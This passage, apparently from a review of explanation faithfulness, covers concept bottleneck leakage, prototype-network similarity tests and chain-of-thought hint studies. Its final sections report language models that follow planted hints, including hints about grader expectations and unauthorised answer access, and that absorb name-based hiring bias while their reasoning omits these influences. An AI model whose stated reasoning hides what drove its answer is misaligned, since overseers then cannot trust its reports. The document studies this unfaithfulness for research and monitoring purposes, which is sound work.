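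*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) avoids this blind spot by defining leakage for one score at a time. A score leaks if it carries more information about the answer, or about some other concept, than its own true concept does. A "black wings" score that reveals too much about beak shape would count as leaking even if beak shape were also in the list of concepts. However, these quantities are hard to estimate when the model represents a concept with many numbers.

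### Why a true correction can cause an error

In the wing example, an expert sees wings in a photograph of species A and changes the score from 0.91 to 1. The new score is correct, but the classifier now predicts B. If the expert does this for every photograph, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, because the corrections erase the only information that distinguished the species.

Correcting a trained model's concept scores can make its predictions worse. Koh and colleagues found that replacing the scores with the true concepts slightly increased the error of an X-ray model trained with too small a λ. The leaky clothing model of Kalampalikis and colleagues lost accuracy as they corrected more concepts, ending at about 60%, the accuracy that the true concepts allow. In tests by Havasi and colleagues, soft models with joint or sequential training got worse as concepts were corrected and still made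 mistakes when every concept was right.

Even without leakage, corrections can fail because the true values are unlike the inputs the classifier was trained on. A classifier trained on an encoder's scores may never have received an exact 0 or 1. The bird models of Koh and colleagues passed on raw scores with no fixed maximum, so the researchers had to represent "yes" by a value near the top of the range seen in training. Switching to probabilities made corrections work better but raised the error rate from 19.9% to 22.4%.

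Correcting a score to its true value is still a more informative test than changing it arbitrarily, because the correction shows whether the classifier responds to the score as a reader would expect from the concept's name.

### The right score from the wrong part of the image

A score can also be misleading without carrying extra information. For example, an encoder might output a hard yes for "black wings" whenever it detects a thick beak, because every thick-beaked bird in its training photographs had black wings. On such photographs the score matches the true concept exactly, so leakage is zero. Editing the score changes the answer, and correcting it does no harm. But if someone repainted the wings white in the photograph, the score would stay the same.

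Both models pass the causal-use test, but each fails on a different one of the four questions from the loan case. The wing model with scores of 0.91 and 0.99 fails on stated content, because its classifier uses the number for something other than wings. The beak model's classifier may use "black wings" as a reader would expect, but the model fails on what determined the rationale, as happened when a postcode produced the sentence "income too low". Comparing true and predicted concepts can reveal the leaking score, but revealing the beak's influence requires changing the image.

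Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this failure with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a score. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", three mapping methods all failed to pick out the leg. The same was true of independently trained models, so the cause cannot be joint training alone. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps, some of which marked the bird's eye as especially important for unrelated concepts. Its models also scored features such as bill length without needing the pixels that showed them.

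The majority vote in the bird data probably explains much of this. If most ravens have black wings, every photograph of a raven is labelled "black wings", even when the wings are hidden. The encoder can then do well by recognising the raven and recalling its attributes, although the model is meant to predict the concepts first and use them to predict the species. Results on chest X-rays in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) support this explanation. When all images of a class shared the same concept labels, the maps for different concepts looked almost alike. Labelling each image individually produced distinct maps, although some still fell outside the correct region.

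Saliency maps are themselves post-hoc explanations, and Margeloiu and colleagues concede that existing saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept models. Koh and colleagues tested reliance on the background without using saliency maps. They pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The concept models misidentified the species in about 48% of images, compared with 63% for a standard network, so the named concepts reduced reliance on the background. But about 7% of the individual concept predictions were wrong, roughly double the rate on ordinary photographs. This suggests that the background still influenced the scores, although some of the increase may come from the artificial images.

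### Removing the extra information

Some obvious remedies for leakage fail. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed unit to absorb the missing third condition in their test, but it did not reliably do so, and the named scores still carried information about that condition. They also tried a method that removes correlations between concept representations, but they could still predict any of three concepts from the representation of any other, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

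Hard scores are more effective because they are only yes or no, so they can't carry extra information in the difference between 0.91 and 0.99. Havasi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of hard models to two causes and offer a remedy for each. One cause is that an ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately, so it can give an animal both fur and scales. They replaced it with an encoder that predicts the concepts in sequence, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones. On the bird data, this raised the share of photographs with every concept right from 68.0% to 81.4%. Species accuracy rose from 79.5% to 81.7%, one point below the best soft model. On hospital records, the new model predicted a warning score from vital signs slightly more accurately than any soft model. Correcting its concept predictions improved its accuracy on both datasets. Each training pass through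 the hospital data took about seven times as long as it did for a soft model.

The other cause is a missing concept. For this, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no variables that the model learns for itself. The user can switch the channel off when the named concepts have to account for the whole answer. Comparing predictions with and without it also gives an estimate of how complete the concept list is:

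completeness = I(answer; concepts) / I(answer; concepts and image)

A value of 1 means that the image adds nothing to what the true concepts already reveal about the answer.

Hard scores also discard the encoder's uncertainty, which can be legitimate evidence. Lockhart and colleagues therefore run the encoder many times with random units switched off and average the yes-or-no results. This raised accuracy from 51.9% to 95.2% on a task where uncertainty about the concept was informative. On the task with the useless concept, accuracy stayed at 49.7%, as it should. These tests support the method but don't guarantee that it never leaks, because the average is again a number between 0 and 1.

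Kalampalikis and colleagues keep soft scores but restrict which answers each one can affect. In their clothing model, the designer specifies that "T-shirt" may depend on "tops" but not on "shoes", and the network has no other connections. Accuracy fell to about 57%, just below the 60% limit, so measured leakage was zero. The designer has to know the right connections beforehand, and with a complete concept list, measured leakage would have been zero anyway.

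These remedies all concern the information that the scores pass to the classifier, so they would not stop an encoder from computing its wing scores from the beak. Labelling each image by what is visible in it addresses that problem more directly.

### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can anticipate every concept a future task will need. Concept models that use lists generated by large models also tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. User studies suggest that people value accuracy over interpretability, and a model that uses only information about the listed concepts cannot be accurate if the list lacks something essential. An accurate model must therefore get the missing information from the image in some other way.

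The proposal is to permit what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage, which has two conditions. The representation must preserve the information about the answer that the concepts leave out. It must also keep each concept's information in a separate part, so that correcting a concept changes only that part. In the wing example, this would mean one number for wings and another for whatever else distinguishes A from B. An expert could then set the wing score to 1 without changing the second number.

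To encourage this, training adds a penalty for wrong answers when every concept has its true value. This penalty directly promotes the first condition. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that the second follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected values is simpler than storing the same information again elsewhere. This is a hypothesis, but it has some experimental support. An ordinary network trained with this penalty, but with no penalty for failing to match the concepts, learned to respond usefully to corrections.

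The main experiment used the bird data with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had 500 unnamed units beside the named ones, and another, trained independently, had only the named concepts.

| | With 500 unnamed units | Named concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept quality (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) | 93.7 | 93.9 |

The larger model also benefited more from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models, almost as many as the 4.45 shared by two copies of the smaller model trained from different random starts. Without the extra term in the training loss, the overlap was only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the larger model uses concepts much as the smaller one does, and that critics have not defined interpretability clearly enough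 to test whether leakage reduces it.

This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin concept accuracy or corrections. It is also a reasonable case for preferring the larger model when accuracy matters most. But faithfulness can be tested by checking whether the displayed concepts accurately represent what produced the answer. The larger model gains almost 26 points of accuracy from information that its 22 named concepts do not represent. The overlap in the largest weights does not change this, because hundreds of smaller weights can together determine an answer.

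Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model with an incomplete list of concepts can only partially explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. This conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining what the classifier used to identify it. An incomplete list cannot fully explain the species, but it can still contain everything the classifier used. In a model with hard scores and no side channel it does, even when the answer is wrong, because nothing bypasses the concepts, though the encoder may remain opaque. The reply therefore defends the usefulness of leaky models, which Espinosa Zarlenga describes as offering a partial explanation.

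A partial explanation is less misleading if the reader knows how partial it is. This is easier to find out when the extra information passes through a separate side channel than when it is mixed into a score labelled "has wings". Kalampalikis and colleagues calculate how much of a model's predictive power comes from the named concepts rather than the side channel, and they raise that share by randomly switching the channel off during training. The share is an average over many images, so it doesn't show what decided the answer for a particular image. Readers can at least learn from it that the listed concepts were not the only basis for the answer.

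## Image classifiers that decide by similarity to prototypes

The name of a concept score may not fit what the score measures. Prototype networks show pictures instead of names. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet. To explain why it classified a photograph as a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet displays the bird's head beside the head of a woodpecker from the training data, and the wing beside another wing. Chen and colleagues contrast this with post-hoc methods because the network uses these comparisons to classify the image.

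1. An ordinary image network turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a patch vector, which is a list of at least 128 numbers.
2. The network compares every patch vector with a set of prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. There are ten per species, so 2,000 for 200 species. Training moves each prototype onto the nearest patch vector from a photograph of its own species, so every prototype has a real image to display.
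3. The squared distance d² between a patch vector and a prototype gives a similarity score.
4. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
5. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species. The species with the highest total is the answer.

The formula in the third step is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a d² of 0.1 gives log(1.1 / 0.1001), or about 2.40, and a d² of 1 gives about 0.69. A perfect match gives about 9.21. The woodpecker's head scored 6.50 and its wing 4.39. With weights of 1, the starting value for a species' own prototypes, these two matches add 10.89 points to the woodpecker's total.

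The last step receives only the similarity scores, so the design guarantees their causal use. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks built on the same base, and it was more accurate with two of the six bases.

The classifier uses the scores exactly as displayed, but they do not show which visible property made two patches close. The squared distance is a sum of at least 128 squared differences between unlabelled numbers. A score of 2.40 could come from a shared colour, a shared shape, or something a person would not notice.

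"This looks like that" therefore makes three separate claims:

- the network used the similarity score
- the two patches look alike to a person
- the evidence for the score came from the highlighted region

The design guarantees only that the network used the score.

### Alike to the network but not to the eye

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and patches that look similar to people also score as similar. For each condition, they ran an experiment to show that ProtoPNet can violate it.

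In the first experiment, the researchers took correctly classified bird photographs and added noise too faint for people to see. They chose the noise so that a prototype would match a different part of the bird. In one example, a prototype showing a head had matched the bird's head. With the noise added, it matched the stomach with an even higher score, and the network still named the right species. They then tried this on 200 photographs, counting a success if they could change where any of the five strongest prototypes matched. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93.0% for another.

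The experiment shows that a score can be high without any visible resemblance, but not how often ordinary photographs produce absurd matches, since noise like this would hardly occur by chance. Training the networks to resist such noise cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

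The second experiment is more realistic. JPEG compression shrinks image files but leaves faint artefacts. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species and trained networks on the mixture, which might arise in practice from collecting images from two sources. The artefacts then indicated which half of the species a bird belonged to.

| Base network | Accuracy, test photographs compressed as in training | Accuracy, original test photographs |
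|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

About half of the photographs are identical in the two test sets, because images of those species were never compressed. The whole drop therefore comes from the other half, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. In the examples that Hoffmann and colleagues show, removing the compression also sharply reduced similarity to the strongest prototype, although the photographs looked almost the same.

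The explanation does not show that compression affects the similarity score. A user would see a bird's head beside a similar head, with a high score, and would have no reason to suspect that the file format mattered. Compressing random photographs during training, regardless of species, largely solved the accuracy problem, and all three networks then scored between 74% and 78% on both test sets. The similarity scores also became steadier, but still varied somewhat. However, people can apply this remedy only if they already know about the artefacts. Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are often useful. They worry most about medical images, where people are less likely to notice a strange match than they are with birds.

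### Red feet or webbed feet

One reply is to find out which property a prototype responds to and tell the user. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, altered photographs in five ways, changing the hue, shape, texture, contrast or saturation. The importance of a property is the drop in similarity:

importance = similarity with the original photograph − similarity with the altered photograph

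They compared the same patch both times, and adjusted the five alterations so that each moved the patch vectors by the same distance on average. Otherwise a property might have seemed important only because they had changed it more. They also averaged the results over the training photographs to get a general description of each prototype, giving more weight to those that matched it well.

The results often agreed with what a person would guess, such as yellow being important for a prototype of a yellow bird. One exception was a prototype that showed webbed feet, for which hue mattered most and shape hardly at all. When Nauta and colleagues checked which birds of other species matched it best, they found birds with red feet. Another prototype appeared to show a red eye, yet it matched black-eyed birds because it responded to the light and dark stripes around the eye. These checks used unaltered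 photographs, so strange-looking images cannot explain what they found.

Users need an explanation of each particular match as well as a fixed caption for the prototype. One prototype depended mainly on shape on average, but some photographs matched it because of their hue, texture or contrast.

Nauta and colleagues were right to alter the photographs, because editing the score could not reveal the red feet, just as editing the sentence could not reveal the postcode in the loan case. However, their method can find only the properties that someone has thought to vary, and altering one property can affect another. For example, smoothing away texture can slightly change shape.

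A more ambitious reply is to make the network's measure of similarity match people's. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on these networks, describes several attempts. One trains a model on people's preferences and uses it to reweight, replace and retrain prototypes. Another shows several patches for each prototype, but users still have to work out what the patches have in common. A third separates colour from other features but leaves shape and texture unexplained.

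Human and network judgements of similarity still differ. A survey by Elhadri and colleagues cites a study that measured the difference and found a clear mismatch. The study included a ProtoTree, a related network that arranges its comparisons in a decision tree. In one example, the tree gave scores of 0.960 to 0.993, out of a maximum of 1, to pairs of patches that people might well find dissimilar. The survey lists alignment with human concepts as a task for future research.

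A person and a network could agree completely about which patches match, but for different reasons. Both might match one pair of red webbed feet with another, the person because of the webbing and the network because of the colour. Such agreement makes an explanation more plausible, but only an experiment like that of Nauta and colleagues can show whether the reasons are the same.

### Evidence from outside the box

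ProtoPNet also draws a rectangle on the photograph to show the user where to look. It enlarges its 7-by-7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and uses the smallest rectangle that contains the highest 5% of values. This treats each patch vector as a description of the pixels at the same position.

A patch vector can depend on much more than that. Each layer of a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, computes its numbers from small neighbourhoods in the layer before. If the neighbourhoods are 3 by 3, a number in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 by 5, and one in the third on 7 by 7. The area grows faster whenever the network shrinks its grid. The area that can influence a patch vector is called its receptive field, and after many layers it may cover the entire photograph. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks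 and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, point out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the size of this field but never uses it.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested how much the pixels outside a prototype's box affect its score. For each photograph, they found the strongest prototype and drew its box using the highest 10% of values. They altered only the pixels outside the box, to lower the prototype's score as much as possible. If all the evidence came from inside the box, the score could not change.

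ProtoPNet's score fell by 23.7% on average, its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, and the box often moved. TesNet, a similar network that projects patch vectors onto its prototypes instead of measuring distances, lost only 3.4% of its score, although its accuracy fell by 5.8 points. The changes were deliberately harmful, so these results show how much the pixels outside the box can affect the score, not how much they contribute in an ordinary photograph.

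Sacha and colleagues also propose a remedy. During training, they run the network a second time on a copy of the photograph with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalise any difference between the two similarity maps. They also cover random rectangles in some of the training photographs. With both measures, ProtoPNet's score fell by only 1.7% in the same test. Accuracy was 76.5% before the alterations, so the remedy did not reduce it, and 74.0% after them. The second run made training about 40% slower. This is a good result, although the search for harmful changes was limited and others may exist.

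Xu-Darme and colleagues improve the display without changing the network, replacing the enlarged map with saliency maps made by either of two methods. To compare these with the original display, they deleted the pixels that each one ranked highest, up to 2% of the photograph, and measured how much of the score remained. If a method is accurate, deleting the pixels it ranks highest should make the score drop quickly.

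When researchers deleted pixels from photographs of cars according to the original display, an average of 88% of ProtoPNet's score remained, compared with 68% when they used the best saliency method. The gap was smaller for birds, probably because the researchers had cropped those photographs so closely that even a poorly placed box would usually contain some of the bird.

ProtoTree's original display made the network look worse than it was. In that display, 35.4% of the prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs seemed to show background instead of birds. With the better saliency method, both figures fell to 0.5%. ProtoPNet improved much less, and with one base network about 10% of its prototypes still seemed to show background.

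A misplaced box is arguably a fault of the display, not of the prototype network's reasoning, and the ProtoTree results support this. But the design's guarantee does not extend to saliency maps, so Xu-Darme and colleagues had to test them separately. Even a better map shows only which pixels mattered. It might correctly highlight the feet and still leave a user thinking that the network had recognised webbing.

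### The same prototypes with a different answer

Even if every match looked right and every box were accurate, the display could still leave out too much, because it shows a handful of prototypes while the decision uses all of them. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate this with an invented classifier for emperor and royal penguins that has five prototypes but displays only the one with the highest score.

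| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, first image | Score, second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Total for emperor | | | 47 | 137 |
| Total for royal | | | 115 | 115 |

Both images get the same explanation, a royal beak with a score of 8. The classifier labels the first bird a royal penguin and the second an emperor penguin. The displayed score is accurate and the classifier used it in both cases, but the score alone does not determine the label.

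Soria and colleagues therefore look for abductive explanations, which are sets of conditions such that every input meeting them gets the same answer. Their explanations are *latent* because the conditions concern the network's internal vectors and scores instead of pixels. The simplest procedure adds scores to the explanation one at a time, from highest to lowest, and checks after each one whether the remaining scores could still change the answer.

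For the first penguin, the highest score is 8, for the royal beak, so the other four scores must lie between 0 and 8. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the three prototypes that favour the emperor each score 8 and the crests score 0. The emperor would then win by 216 to 120, so the beak score alone does not guarantee the answer. The next-highest score is 3, for the emperor's neck patch, so the remaining three scores cannot exceed 3. In the worst case, the royal penguin now wins by 95 to 81. The explanation therefore needs both scores, including the one that measures resemblance to the losing species.

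Real networks needed many more scores with this procedure, averaging about 9 per explanation for handwritten digits, 25 for cars, 78 for breeds of cats and dogs, and 239 for birds. ProtoPNet usually displays ten. Wrong answers needed more scores than correct ones. For cars, the averages were about 141 for wrong answers and 12 for correct ones.

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the original explanations from these networks are misleading, meaning that an image with a different answer could have the same displayed scores. This conclusion may be too strong, because their check allows any combination of scores within the limits, including combinations that no real photograph would produce. A shorter explanation might be enough for every photograph that exists, but the user can't tell whether it is from the ten prototypes displayed.

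This method applied only to networks that measure ordinary distance. In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extend it to networks that compare the angles between vectors, treat prototypes as probability distributions, or combine the scores differently. For each type, they work out how far the known scores limit the unknown ones. In PIP-Net, for instance, a patch's similarities to all the prototypes add up to 1, so if its similarity to one prototype is 0.9, its similarities to the others add up to 0.1.

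In every case, any image that meets the listed conditions is guaranteed to get the same answer from that network, but the length of the list varies a great deal. These are the average lengths for bird photographs when the procedure adds scores from the highest down.

| Network | Accuracy | Scores needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| Network with probability distributions as prototypes | 81.4% | 95 |
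| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

PIP-Net's figure shows that a guaranteed explanation can be short enough to read without much loss of accuracy. Soria and colleagues attribute the short explanations to its weights, which are never negative and mostly zero, so few prototypes can affect the score for any given species. But the length varied widely between photographs, and on a set of flower photographs the shortest explanations for PIP-Net averaged 103 scores. Removing redundant prototypes would shorten the explanations for all the networks, but the researchers did not do this.

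They also tried geometric explanations, which use known distances between vectors to limit unknown ones. For example, if two prototypes are 5 units apart and a patch is 1 unit from the first, it must be between 4 and 6 units from the second. These explanations list pairs of patches and prototypes. For ProtoPNet's bird photographs, they averaged 1,950 pairs with one method and 1,349 with another, which took about 41 minutes per photograph. For TesNet and the network with probability distributions, both geometric methods ran out of time on the birds.

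Anyone can print all 2,000 scores and check the sum, which is a real advantage over an ordinary network. But even the complete list doesn't show what produced the scores. A guaranteed explanation for one of the networks that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on compressed photographs would prove that the similarity scores it listed were enough to determine the species. The pictures beside those scores would still show birds' heads and wings, and the user would not know that compression had raised the scores.

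## Chains of thought that carry the effect of an unmentioned hint

A chain of thought consists of ordinary sentences, so it could mention anything that influenced the answer, whereas the pictures and scores a prototype network displays cannot show that compression raised a score. Researchers use the hint test to check whether a chain of thought does mention what influenced the answer.

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
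2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. If the model switches to B, they read its chain of thought to see whether it mentions the professor.

If the chain of thought doesn't mention the professor, the hint influenced the answer without being reported. Researchers can test for this without examining the model's internals because they planted the hint themselves.

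Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to questions, such as answers attributed to authority figures. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

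### How often newer models mention the hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews both studies and repeats the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, most of them newer. The hints moved the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4, as judge, found that 69.7% of those chains acknowledged the hint, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also scored the same chains with a second method, which first searched for telltale phrases and then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three judge models.

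| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

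The choice of judge changes the rate for the professor hint by more than 43 points. The phrase search counts any chain that refers to what the professor said, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain relied on it. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young argues that such rates are not an objective property of a model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 74.8% in the new test, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement, and possible changes to the model since 2025.

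Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also failed to reproduce the old DeepSeek-R1 figures. *Hint-Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (2026), its post on the test, covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Redwood Research found that several Claude models still used hints, though less than older models did. Anthropic had written in its documentation for those models that the test no longer worked because they had largely stopped using hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints at some of the highest rates and rarely mentioned them, but OpenAI publishes only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out some mentions.

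All 30 models were also less likely to acknowledge correct hints than incorrect ones, with a median gap of 34 points. Some of this gap may come from models getting a question right on the second attempt without using the hint. After Redwood Research removed the questions that models sometimes got right without a hint, the median gap was still 19 points.

A chain of thought can mention a hint without admitting that the model used it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models for opinions, for instance on a county board's vote about resettling refugees, and gave them clues to the user's own views. They counted a chain as admitting use of the clue only if it stated the decision to tailor the answer to those views. All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material such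 as emails than when they had a plain summary. They also did so less often when the clue came from a tool than when the same wording appeared in the user's message, by 8 to 77 points. The answers followed the clue in roughly half the cases under every condition, so the lower rates do not mean that the models missed it.

All of these figures concern the chain of thought, but people often see only the final response. Young searched the chains and the responses for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains and 28.6% of the responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero.

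### Around the chain or through it

If a chain of thought omits the hint, the hint might have affected the answer directly, without the chain having any effect. The causal-use criterion would correctly reject that chain. But the hint might instead have changed what the model wrote in the chain, and the model might then have based its answer on that text. That chain would pass the criterion even though it omits why the model wrote it that way.

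The original hint test cannot distinguish these cases, because two chains can both leave out the professor and still differ in every sentence. This is easy to miss. *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* (2024), a widely read blog post, described Turpin and colleagues as holding the chain roughly constant while the answer changed, which would have been evidence for the direct path. The post's author later withdrew that description.

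Causal mediation analysis separates the paths by mixing questions and chains that did not originally belong together. Let *p*(question, chain) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading that question and that chain. The "old chain" is the one the model wrote without the hint, and the "hint-shaped chain" is the one it wrote with the hint. Then, averaging over many questions,

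natural direct effect = *p*(hinted question, old chain) − *p*(plain question, old chain)

natural indirect effect = *p*(plain question, hint-shaped chain) − *p*(plain question, old chain)

As an invented example of the calculation, suppose the hint-shaped chain never mentions the hint and the hinted answer has the following probabilities.

| | Old chain | Hint-shaped chain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.10 | 0.60 |
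| Hinted question | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The direct effect is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 and the indirect effect is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The total effect is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, which is 0.05 more than their sum. The extra 0.05 appears only when the hint and the hint-shaped chain are both present, perhaps because arguments for B affect the model's answer more when it has also read that a professor favours B.

This chain does very well by the causal-use criterion, because replacing the old chain with it changes the probability by half. But a reader would have no idea that the professor was involved. The model wrote the replacement chain with the hint present, so the chain also keeps whatever influence the hint had on it, unlike a sentence typed in by hand.

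### Moving a chain one sentence at a time

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used this idea to find out where in a chain the hint takes effect. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, with a professor's hint favouring a wrong answer. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points, and for each one picked out a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they transplanted the chain in stages:

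1. They cut the chain off after a given sentence.
2. They placed the part before the cut after the same question without the hint.
3. They let the model continue from there 100 times and counted the hinted answers.
4. They repeated this for every sentence in the chain.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually along the chain, not at any single sentence. *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* (2025), an earlier post about these experiments, gives an illustration in which the model chooses the wrong answer 10% of the time on its own and 30% of the time after the first eight sentences of a hinted chain. The hint is no longer in the prompt at that point. The model is continuing an argument that already leans towards the wrong answer, and it does not immediately correct it.

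Macar and colleagues use the term "nudged reasoning" for chains of thought that are influenced by a hint but don't mention it. While writing a chain, a model repeatedly chooses which fact to recall, how to phrase it, and whether to reconsider. Each time, the hint makes choices that favour the hinted answer slightly more likely. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often in chains written with a hint.

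Small nudges can add up to a large effect. Suppose, in another invented case, that a chain contains ten such choices and each multiplies the odds of the hinted answer by 1.3. If the probability of that answer starts at 0.10 (odds of 1 to 9), the first choice raises it only to about 0.13, but all ten together raise it to about 0.60 (odds of about 1.5 to 1). A reader looking for the sentence where the reasoning goes wrong may not find one.

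In informal tests described in *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning*, smaller models flagged nothing wrong with the hinted chains, and even frontier models often accepted the reasoning, although they could easily answer the same questions correctly on their own. A simple word-counting classifier could tell hinted chains from unhinted ones with 65% to 75% accuracy, partly because the hinted chains contained fewer expressions of doubt. This is better than chance, but the classifier's result would not show a reader what the hint was.

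Macar and colleagues selected chains that ended in the hinted answer, so some of the gradual rise would probably occur even without the hint. Transplanting a chain that had reached the same wrong answer by chance would presumably also make the model more likely to give that answer. The rise is therefore evidence that the text carries the answer. The model also reached the hinted answer more often when it had seen the hint, and this is the evidence that the hint is responsible for the text.

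The timing also depends on the kind of hint. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) repeated the transplants with the same model on 40 chains about medical questions, none of which mentioned the misleading sentence the researchers had added. That sentence was a fabricated clinical claim for half of the chains and a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct for the other half. In the typical chain, the wrong answer reached a probability of 0.5 about 35% of the way through when the hint was a fabricated claim, but only after 72% when it was a bare assertion. They point out that they had no comparable chains written without a misleading sentence, so the late rise may partly reflect how a model ordinarily settles on an answer near the end. Steady nudging may therefore be a better description of hints that supply something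 to reason about than of hints that only name an answer.

### A candidate who is "too senior"

A name on a résumé can influence a model the way a hint does. Macar and colleagues asked another small model, Qwen3-8B, whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They changed only the name on each résumé, using names stereotypically associated with Black or white women and men. They chose eight résumés on which the model's decision varied from run to run, and generated 500 chains of thought for each version.

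To find out which sentences mattered, they had the model continue once from every sentence in every chain, then grouped sentences with similar meanings. A group's effect is the average change in the chance of an interview after the model writes a sentence of that kind. Remarks that a previous job was more senior than the advertised one were among those that lowered that chance the most.

They then compared the chains for Black women and white men. Sentences that appeared more often for one group tended to have effects in the direction of the model's overall bias, though the correlation was a modest 0.25. In a separate regression, the presence or absence of particular kinds of sentence accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. This result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. A regression is also weaker evidence than a transplant, because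 the sentences may be correlated with other differences between chains. Still, most of the bias seems to have passed through the written reasoning.

This is similar to the loan case, except that the lender's stated reason was false. Here the candidate's previous job may really be senior, and the model may count this against the candidate. The chain doesn't mention that the name changed how likely the model was to raise this point, or to add that experience could be an advantage. Someone checking the chain against the résumé would find every statement accurate.

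### Influence without disclosure, and disclosure without influence

If a chain of thought can carry a hint's effect without mentioning the hint, then how much the chain influences the answer is separate from how much it discloses. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured both. They gave models a hint from a professor or from metadata, kept the cases where the answer changed to match the hint, and tracked the model's confidence in that answer at each step of its chain of thought.

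The researchers expected that when a chain of thought didn't mention the hint, the model's confidence in the hinted answer would stay flat, because if the hint alone had settled the answer, confidence should have been high from the start. In models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, confidence often climbed over the course of these chains instead. In models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, confidence mostly stayed flat, even when the chain openly acknowledged the hint.

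| | Chain mentions the hint | Chain omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
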